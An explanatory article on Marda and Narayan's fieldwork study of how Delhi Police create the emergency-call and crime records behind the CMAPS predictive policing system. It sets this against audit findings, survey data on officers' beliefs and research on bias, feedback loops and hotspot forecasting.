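# Article 19's research on data practices in New Delhi's predictive policing system

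## What Delhi Police planned and why researchers examined its data

"Data in New Delhi's Predictive Policing System," a research paper by Vidushi Marda and Shivangi Narayan, examines the crime records that Delhi Police collect and use to decide where to send officers. It appeared in January 2020 at FAT*, a computer-science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Based on fieldwork inside Delhi Police, Marda and Narayan argued that the data meant for the force's new crime-prediction system reflected officers' assumptions about poor people, minorities and women, and that decisions based on it would most harm groups who were already vulnerable.

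Marda was then a senior programme officer at Article 19, a London-based human rights organisation that campaigns for freedom of expression and is named after the article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that protects it. Her work there dealt with the regulation of technology, unequal power and fundamental rights, according to Analytics India Magazine's *In Conversation With Vidushi Marda, Senior Programme Officer at ARTICLE-19*. Narayan was a doctoral student in sociology at Jawaharlal Nehru University in New Delhi and had reported on technology and e-governance for the magazine *Governance Now*. In the week of the conference she also published an essay for general readers, *Predictive policing and the construction of the criminal* (2020). She later published a book on her research among the Delhi police, *Predictive Policing and The Construction of The 'Criminal'*.

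### Forecasts about places and forecasts about people

Predictive policing means using past or live data to forecast crime and direct police work. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) divided such systems into place-based ones, which forecast where a crime may occur in a given period, and person-based ones, which forecast who will be involved, as perpetrator or victim.

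Place-based forecasts direct patrols to particular blocks, so everyone who lives or works there sees more of the police, while person-based forecasts single out individuals. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) gave the example of a Chicago police "heat list" of about 400 people whom an analysis of arrests and locations had marked as likely to be involved in violence. In late 2013, a police commander visited one of them, 22-year-old Robert McDaniel, to warn him against committing further crimes. McDaniel had no violent record and no recent contact with the police.

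Hotspot maps are the most common place-based tool. Staff plot recorded incidents on a digital map of the city, and the areas where incidents cluster are the hotspots. The map shows only past incidents, so using it as a forecast means assuming that future crimes will cluster in the same places. The simplest forecast uses last week's incidents as the prediction for the coming week.

A more refined method is kernel density estimation. Sriram, Sinha and Choudhary (2026), in *Predictive Hotspot Mapping for Data-driven Crime Prediction*, used a version of it with Delhi Police. In its simplest form, the estimated density of crime at a place *s*, given *n* past incidents at places *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, is

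f(s) = (1/n) × [K(s − s₁) + K(s − s₂) + … + K(s − sₙ)]

where K is a function that is highest at zero and falls away with distance. Each past incident therefore raises a small mound of risk around itself, and the hotspots are where the mounds pile up. Every term in that sum is a *recorded* incident. A robbery that nobody reported adds nothing, and one that a clerk put in the wrong street raises its mound in the wrong street. The mathematics has no way to notice either error, which is why the making of the records matters so much to what follows.

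*A Fuzzy Logic Framework for Community-Aware Crime Hotspot Detection* (2026) presents crime prediction as an aid to decisions and cautions that policing hotspots is not the same as preventing crime.

### CMAPS on paper

Delhi Police mapped crime before it had predictive software. Staff gathered electronic data every 15 days and made the maps manually. Joint commissioners prepared reports and sent them to the special commissioner for law and order, who briefed the police chief. Business Standard's *Delhi police to use space tech for crime control* (7 February 2016), a news-agency report, described this routine and announced its replacement.

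The replacement was CMAPS, the Crime Mapping, Analytics and Predictive System. Delhi Police had signed a memorandum of understanding for it in December 2015 with the Advanced Data Processing Research Institute (ADRIN), part of the Indian Space Research Organisation. According to *CAG report card finds Delhi Police lacking*, a commentary on a later government audit, the partners agreed to develop a web application that would run at police headquarters and open in a browser at every police station. The senior officer who spoke to the press in February 2016 said that the first version ran on standalone computers and that the web application would come in the second phase.

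He promised a good deal more. Crime mapping would be live. Officers would carry handheld devices with a connection to a central processor holding the records of more than 200,000 offenders, so that they could look people up at the scene and would not need to return to the station to file reports. Every distress call would turn into a digital message showing the caller's position. The police would be able to identify gangs in particular areas in real time. If chain snatching rose in one district, commanders would see where and send teams there, and a specific prediction might even lead to arrests. The announcement named no forecasting method and did not mention errors in the underlying records. (How much of this existed by 2019 is a matter for the audit.)

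The plan combined forecasts about places with forecasts about people. *Tracing The Rise of Predictive Policing in India*, by the New Delhi digital-rights group SFLC.in, lists live hotspot mapping, patterns of criminal behaviour and "suspect analysis" among the functions of CMAPS. Hotspot mapping concerns places, while suspect analysis and the handheld devices concern people.

The system was to use data from Dial 100, Delhi's police emergency number, and from the Crime and Criminal Tracking Network and Systems (CCTNS), a national database of police records. The Indian government launched CCTNS in 2009, after the Mumbai attacks of November 2008 exposed how little information police forces shared with one another. The core of the database is the First Information Report (FIR), the formal record that opens a criminal investigation in India.

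CCTNS was ill-equipped to supply a live map. Narayan (2017), in *What ails smart policing in India?*, found that the system reached Delhi only in 2015, three years after its national deadline. At the one station she studied, in the upper-middle-class neighbourhood of Vasant Kunj, officers still wrote FIRs in paper registers, and two constables with eight days' training later typed them into the portal.

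### From an emergency call to a dot on the map

That left emergency calls as the main source. Sriram and colleagues describe how a street-crime call moves through the Delhi system, and Marda and Narayan add details about the start and end of that process. In a hypothetical example, a man tears a necklace from a woman's neck outside a metro station at nine in the evening.

People's decisions about whether to call the police affect the crime map in CMAPS, Delhi's predictive policing system, because those who distrust the police or expect nothing from them may not call. When someone dials 100 or the newer number, 112, a call taker in the police control room enters the call in PA-100, the police software that records emergency calls and supplies most of the data for CMAPS. The software adds the date and time automatically.

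Much of the rest is up to the call taker, who judges whether the call is genuine and what sort of crime it describes. Sriram and colleagues explain that snatching means grabbing property by force from an unsuspecting victim, while robbery adds a threat of bodily harm. The call taker may have to distinguish between them based on a few sentences from someone in distress. During the call or just after it, the call taker types a description of the location, in English with some Hindi words, and may also enter map coordinates. If the coordinates are missing, they have to be worked out from the typed address, so a vague address makes the mapped location uncertain.

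The call taker then radios the nearest patrol vehicle. Its crew drives to the caller and judges whether a crime has taken place. Sometimes the victim has changed her mind and left, so the crew has nobody to ask. If the crew finds a crime, it hands the case to the police station responsible for the area, and the control room adds that station's name to the record.

At the station, the victim may not want to file a formal complaint because of the time a case would take. The police also do not turn every complaint into an FIR. In the ordinary procedure that Narayan described in 2017, an investigating officer first looks into the complaint, and the FIR follows from that officer's report. Police sources told Sriram and colleagues that fewer than 15% of control-room calls about street crime become formal complaints.

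Mapping staff can plot an incident before any of this happens, because they can work from the call record. But they also choose what to plot. Marda told Analytics India Magazine that people inside the force decide which offences are worth plotting on the final map and which can be "forgotten or negotiated away". The finished map doesn't show these choices. Narayan's essay points out that the maps use the same colours and icons for rich and poor areas, so a reader sees how many incidents there were but not the circumstances behind them.

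The police prefer calls to FIRs as a measure of street crime because a map made from FIRs alone would leave out more than 85% of street-crime calls. Calls capture far more, but they aren't an exact count of crimes either, because most are never investigated and the database largely records what a call taker typed and a patrol crew concluded.

### The American research and the gap in India

By the time Marda and Narayan went to the conference, researchers in the United States had spent several years on a related concern, that predictive software's forecasts might influence the data used for its later forecasts. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), Kristian Lum's summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) of her article with William Isaac, explains how this happens. Police record more crime where they patrol more, so software trained on those records forecasts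 more crime in the same places. Commanders then send patrols there, and the offences those patrols observe are added to the next day's data.

Lum and Isaac tested the idea on drug offences in Oakland, California. For a comparison with police records, they combined a synthetic population of the city, a statistical stand-in for its real residents, with a national health survey on drug use. This suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. They then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a large American vendor, on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have sent police to Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about equal.

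They simulated the feedback loop by adding 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent patrols and feeding the extra crimes back into it. The gap between the predicted crime rates of targeted and untargeted places kept widening. The simulation shows how such a loop can arise, not what any police force did. The 20% increase was an assumption, and the comparison of places also assumed that people commit drug offences where they live. A year later, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) gave a more rigorous account of the loop in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. They used a mathematical model to prove why systems that update on the crime police discover can keep sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods, whatever the true crime rate.

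Richardson, Schultz and Crawford approached the problem from a legal perspective. They studied thirteen US jurisdictions that had developed or used predictive tools while their police were under government investigation or court-monitored agreements over corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. In nine of them, data from the period of misconduct was available to the predictive system; for the other four, the evidence was inconclusive. They acknowledged that availability did not prove use. They found strong evidence that such data had gone into Chicago's system, but elsewhere police and vendor secrecy often kept them from establishing whether it had been used.

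The Oakland findings may not fully apply to Delhi. The Oakland feedback loop depends on offences that police find themselves, such as drug possession, whereas Delhi's maps draw largely on calls from the public, and more patrols in a neighbourhood do not automatically produce more calls. Some American vendors made this point in their own defence. PredPol left drug offences and traffic citations out of its predictions, and HunchLab said that for quality-of-life offences it tended to use the public's calls, which in its view did not suffer from "enforcement bias". Richardson and colleagues answered that calls can reflect callers' prejudices, and that police have discretion even over what to record as a crime. They also cited a 2018 review by the US National Academies that treated racial bias in calls for service as an open question.

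*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) still makes this distinction. It ties the feedback loop mainly to offences that police discover, and lists uneven reporting by the public as a separate risk of hotspot prediction. The American research therefore gave good reason to distrust Delhi's police records but could not show what was wrong with them, because that depended on who called the police and what officers did with the calls.

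Very little was public on this point, and even the inputs were uncertain. Narayan wrote in 2017 that CMAPS was mapping hotspots for 13 kinds of crime without CCTNS data, because the connection was incomplete, the FIRs lacked map coordinates, and FIRs without the underlying complaints would give a skewed picture. Her 2020 essay says the maps drew on both emergency calls and FIRs, so the mapping staff may by then have been getting FIRs some other way.

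Marda and Narayan at first hoped to examine datasets, models and outcomes, much as the American researchers had. After some time inside the force, they decided to start several steps earlier, with how the data was created and what the people who created it assumed. They could observe this at the Digital Mapping Division, which made Delhi Police's hotspot maps by hand. Marda said the division's work was to form the basis of CMAPS.

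## What the fieldwork inside Delhi Police found

Marda and Narayan did ethnographic research at the Digital Mapping Division, watching people work and asking them about what they did. Narayan dates her conversations with policemen to 2017, about three years before the paper appeared. The fieldwork also covered call takers at the Dial 100 centre and the company that supplied the force's mapping software.

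Both researchers also described the work outside the paper. In her interview with Analytics India Magazine, Marda summarised two of the paper's findings about call taking. Narayan's essay includes more of the conversations. She notes that some of her call-centre material also appears in the paper, but the essay's wider argument is her own. She identifies her informants only as policemen and call takers and doesn't say how many there were, so the essay is good evidence that some people in the force held certain beliefs, but not of how many did. She also cites Delhi Police's own annual report, released in January 2019, which blamed rising crime on migrants and on the frustrations of young people. This suggests the beliefs went beyond a few individuals.

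The researchers had good reason to turn from datasets to the people who create them. If a call taker dismisses a robbery as a quarrel and records it that way, nobody who analyses the data later can tell it from the actual quarrels.

### What call takers and officers assumed about callers

Marda told Analytics India Magazine that call takers treated calls from poorer people less seriously than calls from affluent areas. Narayan's conversations with call takers at the call centre suggest why. Some told her that only poor areas dialled 100, not the "posh areas". They said people in poor areas were always fighting with each other and asking the police to step in.

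Narayan argues that call takers with such preconceptions can put calls from slums and immigrant settlements in the wrong category. This is a reasonable inference, but she reports what call takers believed and does not compare calls with the entries they typed. Someone could test it by classifying a sample of recorded calls from rich and poor areas, without knowing where each came from, and checking the results against the database.

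Officers also assumed that callers exaggerated. One told Narayan that callers never reported just a lost wallet, but always one with a lot of cash in it. He thought people did this because they believed the police ignored ordinary complaints. If he was right, the exaggeration led police to discount what callers said, which would deepen callers' distrust and put truthful callers at a disadvantage.

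Marda said that for crimes against women, the police often judged whether a complaint was legitimate by asking whether the woman was at fault, for example because she was out with a male friend or wore revealing clothes. Some policemen described women's clothes to Narayan as "invitations to rape", especially in places popular with young people, such as Khan Market and Connaught Place in central Delhi. Call takers told her that sexual harassment complaints were more about women teaching men a lesson than about harassment. As evidence, they said that when the police arrived, the women asked them to drop the matter.

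A woman may drop a complaint after a patrol car arrives because she fears the man, her family or the months a case would take, or because the officer thinks her clothes invited the offence. The withdrawals that the call takers described are therefore weak evidence that the complaints were false. If officers talk women out of complaining, or dismiss their complaints as spite, the places where men harass women will look safer on the map than they are.

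### Missing addresses and missing offences

Narayan found that the call takers had a poor location database, which worked worst for people without standardised addresses, particularly those in temporary settlements. A caller from a numbered house in a planned neighbourhood can give an address that the software recognises, while a caller from a lane in a settlement may have only a nearby landmark to offer. Even a call taker with no prejudice would have trouble locating the second call. The incident could be left off the map, or it could be mapped to the landmark along with every other incident described the same way, creating a false hotspot.

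The mapping staff then chose which offences to plot. Narayan connects such choices to a larger argument about which crimes interest the police. She cites the scholar Aurora Wallace, who claimed in 2009 that police in cities care mainly about crimes that affect property prices, and the American writer Cathy O'Neil, who argued that police lack the expertise to deal with white-collar crime. O'Neil was writing about the United States. Narayan argues that the point also applies to India, but she does not base this on her fieldwork. She adds that victims seldom report domestic violence, so police statistics miss most of it.

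It makes sense to leave fraud off a map used to direct patrols, because a patrol car cannot prevent mortgage fraud. But people are mistaken when they read a map of street crime as a map of crime in general, or of where criminals live.

### The quiet "Muslim areas"

One policeman told Narayan that Delhi needed something like the National Register of Citizens, an exercise in the north-eastern state of Assam to identify illegal immigrants. He blamed the city's crime on illegal immigrants and "Muslim areas". When he brought out the crime maps for the previous days, Narayan pointed out that the areas he meant looked free of crime. The policeman replied that the residents had nothing worth stealing, so they went to rich areas to steal, and that they did not want police attention at home.

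A hotspot map shows where incidents happen, not where offenders live, so a quiet neighbourhood could in principle be home to thieves who work elsewhere. For the same reason, officers can't judge the residents of a busy neighbourhood from the map. Narayan found that officers did not apply this reasoning consistently. They treated a quiet map of a Muslim area as an aberration, but took even a small rise in incidents there, or in a slum or immigrant settlement, as confirmation of their suspicion that the residents were criminal by nature.

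Probability theory rules this out. For any belief B and any possible observation E,

P(B) = P(B | E) × P(E) + P(B | not E) × P(not E)

The present degree of belief is an average of what it would be after seeing E and after not seeing it. If a rise in crime would make the officer more confident, the absence of a rise has to make him less confident, at least a little. An officer who counts the rise and explains away the quiet has a belief that no map can change. (Narayan illustrates the explaining-away with this conversation. She states the other half as a general observation, without an example.)

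Narayan's observation contradicts the officer's description of the areas, but it doesn't establish how much crime there was. Marda described relations between vulnerable groups and the police as often strained, so residents may not have called the police even when crimes occurred.

Patrol officers reasoned similarly about individuals. They told Narayan that they watched the residents of their beats closely, and that a boy from a humble background with a new motorbike or fancy clothes would draw their attention as a possible associate of gangs or drug dealers. One policeman said this suspicion proved right more often than not, but he had no comparable count for rich boys with new motorbikes because nobody was watching them.

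### Three kinds of bias

According to Narayan, the paper lists historical, representational and measurement bias. These are also the first three of the six sources of harm listed in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019). Suresh and Guttag drew up their list because they found the phrase "biased data" too vague to help people fix problems.

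They illustrate the problem with two engineers. One builds a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles, and improves it by collecting more pictures of women. Her colleague builds a system that predicts which job candidates are suitable, using ratings that people gave to past candidates, and it rarely picks women. He collects more ratings, but the system doesn't improve because the ratings themselves are flawed. More data can make up for a shortage, but it can't correct records that were wrong in the first place.

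Historical bias comes from an unequal world and would remain even if the data recorded that world perfectly. Suresh and Guttag give the example of crime, where a perfect measure might still reflect the history that led to more crime in poorer neighbourhoods. In Delhi, both the police and the mapping company told the researchers that social and economic inequality was the main cause of crime, and the company wanted the police to collect data on it. Narayan sees prejudice against the poor in this wish and compares it to British colonial rule, when the administration classified entire tribes as criminal by birth. But a person can think that poverty leads to crime without thinking that poor people are criminals. If the police and the company are right about the cause, even a perfectly accurate map would lead police to send more patrols to poor areas. If the police also add data on poverty to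 the forecast, it could mark a poor neighbourhood as risky before anyone there has reported a crime.

Representational bias arises when some groups or places appear too often or too rarely in the data. Suresh and Guttag, who call it representation bias, worry mainly about groups with too few examples, but police data can also have too many. Narayan, citing 2018 research by Khanikar, writes that Muslim men and Dalits, members of castes that others once treated as untouchable, are overrepresented among the slum residents whom police registers list as "habitual offenders" or "bad characters". If the well-off really do not dial 100, their neighbourhoods are underrepresented on the hotspot map.

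Measurement bias arises when recorded data are a poor proxy for what they are meant to measure, or when the recording differs between groups. Suresh and Guttag's example from policing is the use of arrests to measure crime, since police arrest more people in the communities they watch most closely. Delhi's maps use a call taker's entry to represent a crime. Errors that mainly affect poor callers or women would distort the maps more than random typing errors, which tend to cancel out with enough data. The watched boy with the motorbike is another example of measurement bias. Suresh and Guttag describe a similar case in which managers monitor one group of factory workers more strictly than others, see more mistakes in that group, and so monitor it even more.

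The three kinds of bias overlap, as they acknowledge. A robbery left off the map because it has no address is a gap in representation, and one mapped to the wrong street is a measurement error. The officer's reading of the quiet "Muslim areas" fits none of the three, because he was interpreting a finished map. Suresh and Guttag call harm at that stage deployment bias, and they mention confirmation bias among the people who use a system's output as one of its causes.

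They also express the difference between the kinds of bias in simple mathematics, which shows why the difference matters for remedies. One function, *s*, selects which cases enter the data. Others, *r* and *t*, turn each case into the features and labels that the computer receives. Representational bias is a fault in *s*, while historical and measurement bias lie in *r* and *t*. A Delhi Police campaign urging everyone to dial 100 would change *s* and might bring in the missing wealthy callers, but the call takers would still classify poor people's calls as they had before. Retraining the call takers might improve how they classify calls, but it would not bring in the missing callers.

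*Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) summarises a later version of the framework, which has seven sources of harm and places these three in the data generation stage, before a model is built. An auditor who examined only CMAPS's forecasting algorithm could find no fault in it and miss all three.

### How much bias, and in which direction

Marda and Narayan watched people make maps by hand. They did not observe CMAPS producing predictions, so they could not measure how much bias reached the software or whether any commander moved a patrol because of it. Marda's warning that such systems risk over-policing vulnerable communities is a forecast based on how the data came about. (Her own conclusion was that police should abandon predictive policing, not repair it.)

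Even the direction of the error is hard to settle, because some of the findings pull against each other. If call takers dismiss calls from poor areas, those areas will look safer than they are. If rich people do not call at all, poor areas will look more dangerous by comparison. Narayan concludes that the statistics feature more poor people than rich, which requires the second effect to win. Roughly, the number of dots in a neighbourhood is

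dots = incidents × share reported × share entered correctly × share located × share plotted

In an invented example, two neighbourhoods have 100 snatchings each, the software locates every call and the staff plot them all. In the rich neighbourhood, victims report 40 snatchings and call takers enter 90% of those correctly, which makes 36 dots on the map. In the poor one, victims report 70 and call takers enter 60% correctly, which makes 42. The poor area looks worse even though call takers enter a smaller share of its calls correctly. If its victims report 50 instead, it gets 30 dots and looks better. A small change in the numbers reverses the result, and the fieldwork provides no real ones to use instead.

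The direction of the error also affects who is harmed. Too many dots on the map would bring a poor neighbourhood more patrols, stops and suspicion. Too few would mean that a resident whose necklace has just been stolen gets too little police attention. Both would be unjust, and they need different corrections. Both may also happen at once for different offences, with police paying too much attention to young men in the slum and too little to women who are harassed.

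Narayan's evidence is also stronger for some groups than for others. The essay includes first-hand remarks from police staff about women, Muslims and poor neighbourhoods, but it quotes no officer on caste, where she relies mostly on earlier scholarship. She later told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that the databases behind India's AI systems are biased by caste, gender, religion and where people live.

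### The case for ethnography

In a 2021 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Marda and Narayan defended ethnography as a way to study AI. The Delhi work is a fair example of what the method can do, because the finished data table doesn't record the judgements that call takers and mapping staff made in producing it. In her 2023 book, which includes a chapter on how the Digital Mapping Division was set up, Narayan argues that AI systems are closely tied to the culture of the people who make and use them, and so reinforce the assumptions those people already hold about criminals.

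In *Key points for an ethnography of AI an approach towards crucial data* (2024), anthropologists at the University of Amsterdam welcomed the growing interest in ethnography but warned that findings about AI may become distorted if researchers do not ground the method properly. They asked for committed (even if short) fieldwork, trust between researchers and the people they study, and attention to data that is subtle, ambiguous or conspicuously absent. Their recommendations are for AI research in general, and their abstract does not mention the Delhi study.

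Narayan's best material meets the last of these demands. She noticed that the neighbourhoods her informant blamed were blank on his own map, and asked him about it. The same policeman also seemed to trust her. He invited her to help, saying that as a research scholar she could propose a survey of illegal immigrants to the police administration. He is unlikely to have asked this of someone he thought had come to expose him, so he was probably saying what he believed. That is still weaker evidence than a record of how he handled the next call from a "Muslim area".

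## What an audit, surveys and call records show

In September 2020, eight months after Marda and Narayan published their paper, India's parliament received an independent account of CMAPS from the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG). The CAG had audited whether Delhi Police had the staff and equipment, including computer systems, to do its job. Its report therefore provides little evidence about whether the force's data was fair to people, but much better evidence of what CMAPS contained.

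### What CMAPS contained in 2019

The auditors found that CMAPS drew largely on PA-100, the emergency-call software. In September 2019, CMAPS still lacked its advanced modules, and its link to CCTNS, the national database of FIRs, was incomplete. The police had no record of contact with the developer after March 2018. The system was closer to a map of emergency calls than to the live predictive system the police had announced in 2016.

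This supports Marda and Narayan's decision to study call takers. It also means the software could not yet have made many predictions, so most of the harm they warned about had yet to happen.

Like CMAPS, another police project, Safe and Secure Delhi, ran into trouble. According to the CAG's press release, the police shelved this data-integration and intelligence project, for which the World Bank was to provide ₹40 crore (400 million rupees), after repeatedly failing to settle on a vendor. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, in *Manpower and Logistics Management in Delhi Police* (2024), noted that the force's IT cell had 25 people for 52 posts and a temporary chief technology officer with no dedicated staff. Staff shortages are a likelier reason for the police losing touch with a developer than doubts about prediction.

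CMAPS may have avoided some bad data because it was not linked to CCTNS. The press release describes "non-essential" CCTNS fields that staff had left blank or filled with junk, and the audit's chapter on computer systems reports junk in mandatory fields too. Staff were also still validating older records moved into the system.

Narayan wrote in 2017 that corrupt officers, sometimes in collusion with politicians, used leftover spaces in paper registers to enter complaints and FIRs under false dates. Nobody could alter an FIR once it was in CCTNS, but a false date on paper would be copied into the system. Emergency calls are time-stamped automatically, so they are a better record of when something happened.

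The audit also shows how much a crime count can depend on the way people report. Registered crime in Delhi was 275% higher in 2019 than in 2013. Most of the increase came from motor vehicle theft, which rose from 14,916 cases to 46,215, and "other theft", which rose from about 12,000 to 191,000. Delhi Police told the auditors that reporting had improved and that victims could now file FIRs for theft online. If that is right, the increase came more from easier reporting than from more theft. Online filing would also have affected the figures unevenly, because Narayan found that most people lacked the internet access or the education to use it.

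### CMAPS after the audit

CMAPS was designed to run on FIRs as well as calls, but Narayan found no CCTNS data in the system, and two years later the auditors found the connection still unfinished. Later descriptions of CMAPS, such as SFLC.in's, often say that it uses both sources. For the period of the fieldwork, the auditors' finding is stronger evidence than these descriptions.

CCTNS has since spread to all 225 Delhi police stations, as of 1 February 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Status of implementation and operationalisation of the Crime and Criminal Tracking Network* (2026). Delhi also ranked first in January and February on the government's CCTNS dashboard, which scores data quality among other things, according to Millennium Post's *Delhi Police continues to top chart on ‘Pragati Dashboard’ in crime tracking*. The dashboard's scores need some caution, because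 in 2017 Narayan found that one page gave the share of Delhi's stations entering their basic crime forms as 80% and a later page gave it as 100%. Even a well-kept CCTNS might not be connected to a crime map.

The best recent evidence on how Delhi Police use maps comes from undated interviews in a 2026 study of emergency calls by Sriram and colleagues. The deputy commissioner in charge of the control room told them that software called CMap largely determines where patrol vans stand. CMap shows the density of the past year's calls, mostly about snatching, robbery and theft, and staff update it monthly. The control room sends a list of high-density places to the district police chiefs, who adjust it using local knowledge. The police do not rely on call data for serious crimes.

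CMap may be a shortened name for CMAPS, since both map emergency calls, but Sriram and colleagues do not connect them. If they are the same, the live system announced in 2016 has become a monthly count of the previous year's calls. Patrol officers said that no predictive tools were in use, and the deputy commissioner described predictive models as a new idea for the force, although it had agreed in 2015 to build a system with "Predictive" in its name.

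The fieldwork could not show that any commander had moved a patrol because of a map, but in the interviews the deputy commissioner described a process in which call records influence where vans wait. If call takers misfile calls from poor areas, those errors can affect where vans wait even without forecasting software.

Other official plans concern different tools. The Public Accounts Committee's *Manpower and Logistics Management in Delhi Police* (2025) reproduces a government reply that lists "hotspot policing" among the force's current methods. The reply also says that tools were under development to forecast "Law & Order events" from field reports and records of earlier events. These tools seem to be meant more for protests and gatherings than for street crime. A 2026 article by Next IAS, *Delhi Police’s AI-Driven Police Reform Model*, describes plans for AI that would identify crime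 hotspots, but Next IAS coaches civil-service exam candidates and is a weak source on police operations. It is not publicly known whether CMAPS was still running in 2025 or 2026.

### Officers' beliefs and the location of police

In a national survey, many police personnel expressed beliefs about Muslims similar to those Narayan heard. For the *Status of Policing in India Report 2019*, the campaign group Common Cause and the Lokniti programme of the Centre for the Study of Developing Societies interviewed 11,834 personnel in 21 states and asked how far various groups were "naturally prone" to committing crimes. About half said Muslims were, with 14% answering "very much" and 36% "somewhat".

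So the policeman who blamed "Muslim areas" was not unusual in his view. The figure is for India as a whole, though, and Delhi's could be higher or lower. Survey answers also don't show how respondents handle calls, since someone may hold the belief and still record a robbery as a robbery.

The auditors suggested that Delhi Police consider hiring a private company to answer calls, which would free officers for other work. The Home Ministry replied that police made better call takers because they knew the city's "demography" and how the force worked. Local knowledge can help, since a person who knows Delhi can place a lane from a nearby landmark. But call takers who told Narayan that poor people were always fighting also thought they knew the city's demography. The police later dropped a plan to outsource 124 call-taking jobs, citing callers' confidentiality.

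A training programme in soft skills and dealing with the public covered 37,611 people, including control-room call takers and station staff. An outside firm is assessing the results. To find out whether the programme improved the crime map, the firm would have to compare how call takers classified similar calls before and after the training.

Overwork could cause errors too. In the six districts the auditors checked, police averaged 12 to 15 hours a day on duty, and stations were 35% short of staff. Exhausted people make mistakes in records whatever they think of the person complaining. If overwork were the only cause, mistakes should be about as common in rich areas as in poor ones, so comparing records from both can help distinguish the two explanations.

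In *The Use of Facial Recognition Technology for Policing in Delhi* (2021), a paper for the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a New Delhi think tank, Jai Vipra compared the distribution of police stations and cameras across the city. Vipra found that Muslims were overrepresented in the more heavily policed areas, and concluded that facial recognition would almost inevitably affect Muslims more. The main examples were Old Delhi and Nizamuddin.

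This matters more for offences that police discover themselves than for Delhi's call-based maps. Camera locations are also only a rough guide to surveillance, because the auditors found that 55% to 68% of one group of 3,870 police cameras worked in 2018–19. By 2023 the share was 84% to 87%, and the Safe City project, a government programme for women's safety, is to add another 10,000 cameras with facial recognition. Vipra's argument about who lives where the cameras are is therefore stronger now than it would have been in 2019.

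### Forecasting the next week's calls

Delhi's call records allow a more direct test of prediction. The police gave Sriram and colleagues, one of whom is a retired police officer, records of 65,057 street-crime calls from October 2019 to March 2021. The researchers removed repeat calls about the same event, which left 51,230.

Their method adds the time of day to the simple density map and its mounds of risk. A call at ten in the evening raises the risk most for that hour and less for the afternoon, and the clock is circular, so that 11:50 pm and 12:10 am count as close together. The mounds are narrow where calls are dense and wider where they are sparse. Each of the past 52 weeks also gets its own weight, which the researchers estimate from the data. In outline, the risk at place *s* and time of day *t* is

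risk(s, t) = w₁ × A₁(s, t) + w₂ × A₂(s, t) + … + w₅₂ × A₅₂(s, t)

where *w* is the weight of a week and *A* is the average height, at that place and time, of the mounds from that week's calls. The weights add up to one.

To make a map, the researchers divided Delhi into 36,263 boxes, each about 200 metres across, and ranked them by risk. They coloured the top fifth red and counted how many of the following week's calls came from red boxes. A fifth of the boxes picked at random would account for about 20% of the calls.

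The first tests covered the evenings of the week of 21 March 2021 and used simpler versions of the method that ignored the time of day. The red boxes contained 60% of events when the density map used one week of calls, and 76% when it used 52 weeks. Marking only the exact locations of the previous week's calls did badly, because street crime rarely recurs on the same spot. Over 25 test weeks, an average of 75% to 80% of events fell in the full method's red boxes, depending on the time of day. Its advantage over the 52-week map was large in the small hours (77% against 68%) but slight in the evening (76% against 75%).

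This is a good result, and it beats some rules of thumb. In one evening forecast, 20 of the city's 191 metro stations fell outside even the top 40% of boxes, although police treat stations as natural targets for snatchers. But some of the success may simply reflect where people are, and the study did not test how well a population map alone would have done.

The researchers also want officers to add their own tips about where crime will occur. They had no real tips to test, so they simulated them by taking some of the following week's events and moving each a short distance. When the tips covered half of the events and were accurate to within 100 metres, the accuracy score rose from 0.909 to 0.948, where random guessing would score about 0.5. Every simulated tip was near a real event, so the experiment cannot show how the map would change if an officer marked a Muslim neighbourhood because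 he distrusted its residents.

### Why predicting calls is not the same as predicting crime

The test compares the calls the method forecasts with the calls the police receive. If the people in a neighbourhood never phone the police, the method forecasts no calls there, none arrive, and the forecast counts as correct. The researchers recommend further work on why people do or don't report crimes.

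The method works because calls keep coming from much the same places. On average, about 90% of red boxes stayed red from one map to the next. Reporting habits can be as stable as crime, so distrust in one year predicts distrust in the next.

The test also left out some calls. The police supplied only calls they had verified, so any they wrongly dismissed as pranks were missing from both the forecast and the results used to check it. About 60% of events had recorded coordinates, and the researchers used Google's mapping service to locate the rest from typed descriptions. They then discarded 5,295 events, about a tenth, because the description was too vague or the location was more than five kilometres from the police station in charge. If vague addresses come mainly from temporary settlements, as the fieldwork suggests, the researchers discarded a larger share of calls from those settlements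 than from planned neighbourhoods.

The five-kilometre check catches only large errors. A circle of that radius covers about 79 square kilometres, while the average station area is about 7, so a call can be mapped well outside the right station's area and still pass. In the last test week, a typical mound was around 50 to 120 metres wide, so a robbery mapped to a landmark half a kilometre away would add almost nothing to the estimated risk at its true location.

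Suppose, using invented figures, that a poor area and a rich area each have 100 street crimes in a month. Victims phone in 60 from the poor area and 30 from the rich one. Call takers record every call from the rich area correctly but misfile or misplace some from the poor area, so those calls don't appear on the map.

| | Poor area: calls on the map | Rich area: calls on the map | Area that looks worse |
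|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of the poor area's calls lost | 40 | 30 | Poor |
| 40 of the poor area's calls lost | 20 | 30 | Rich |

Both areas are still equally dangerous and, as in the earlier snatching example, which one looks worse depends on the number of errors. Suppose the next month is identical and the police can patrol only one area. In the first case, they follow the forecast to the poor area and cover 40 of the 70 mapped calls, or 57%. In the second, they follow it to the rich area and cover 30 of 50, or 60%. Either patrol would cover exactly half of the crimes, even though both forecasts look better than a coin toss.

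Misplaced calls can distort the map more than lost ones. If calls from the poor area are placed in the rich area, each error removes a dot from the poor area and adds one to the rich area, so 16 errors are enough to reverse their order.

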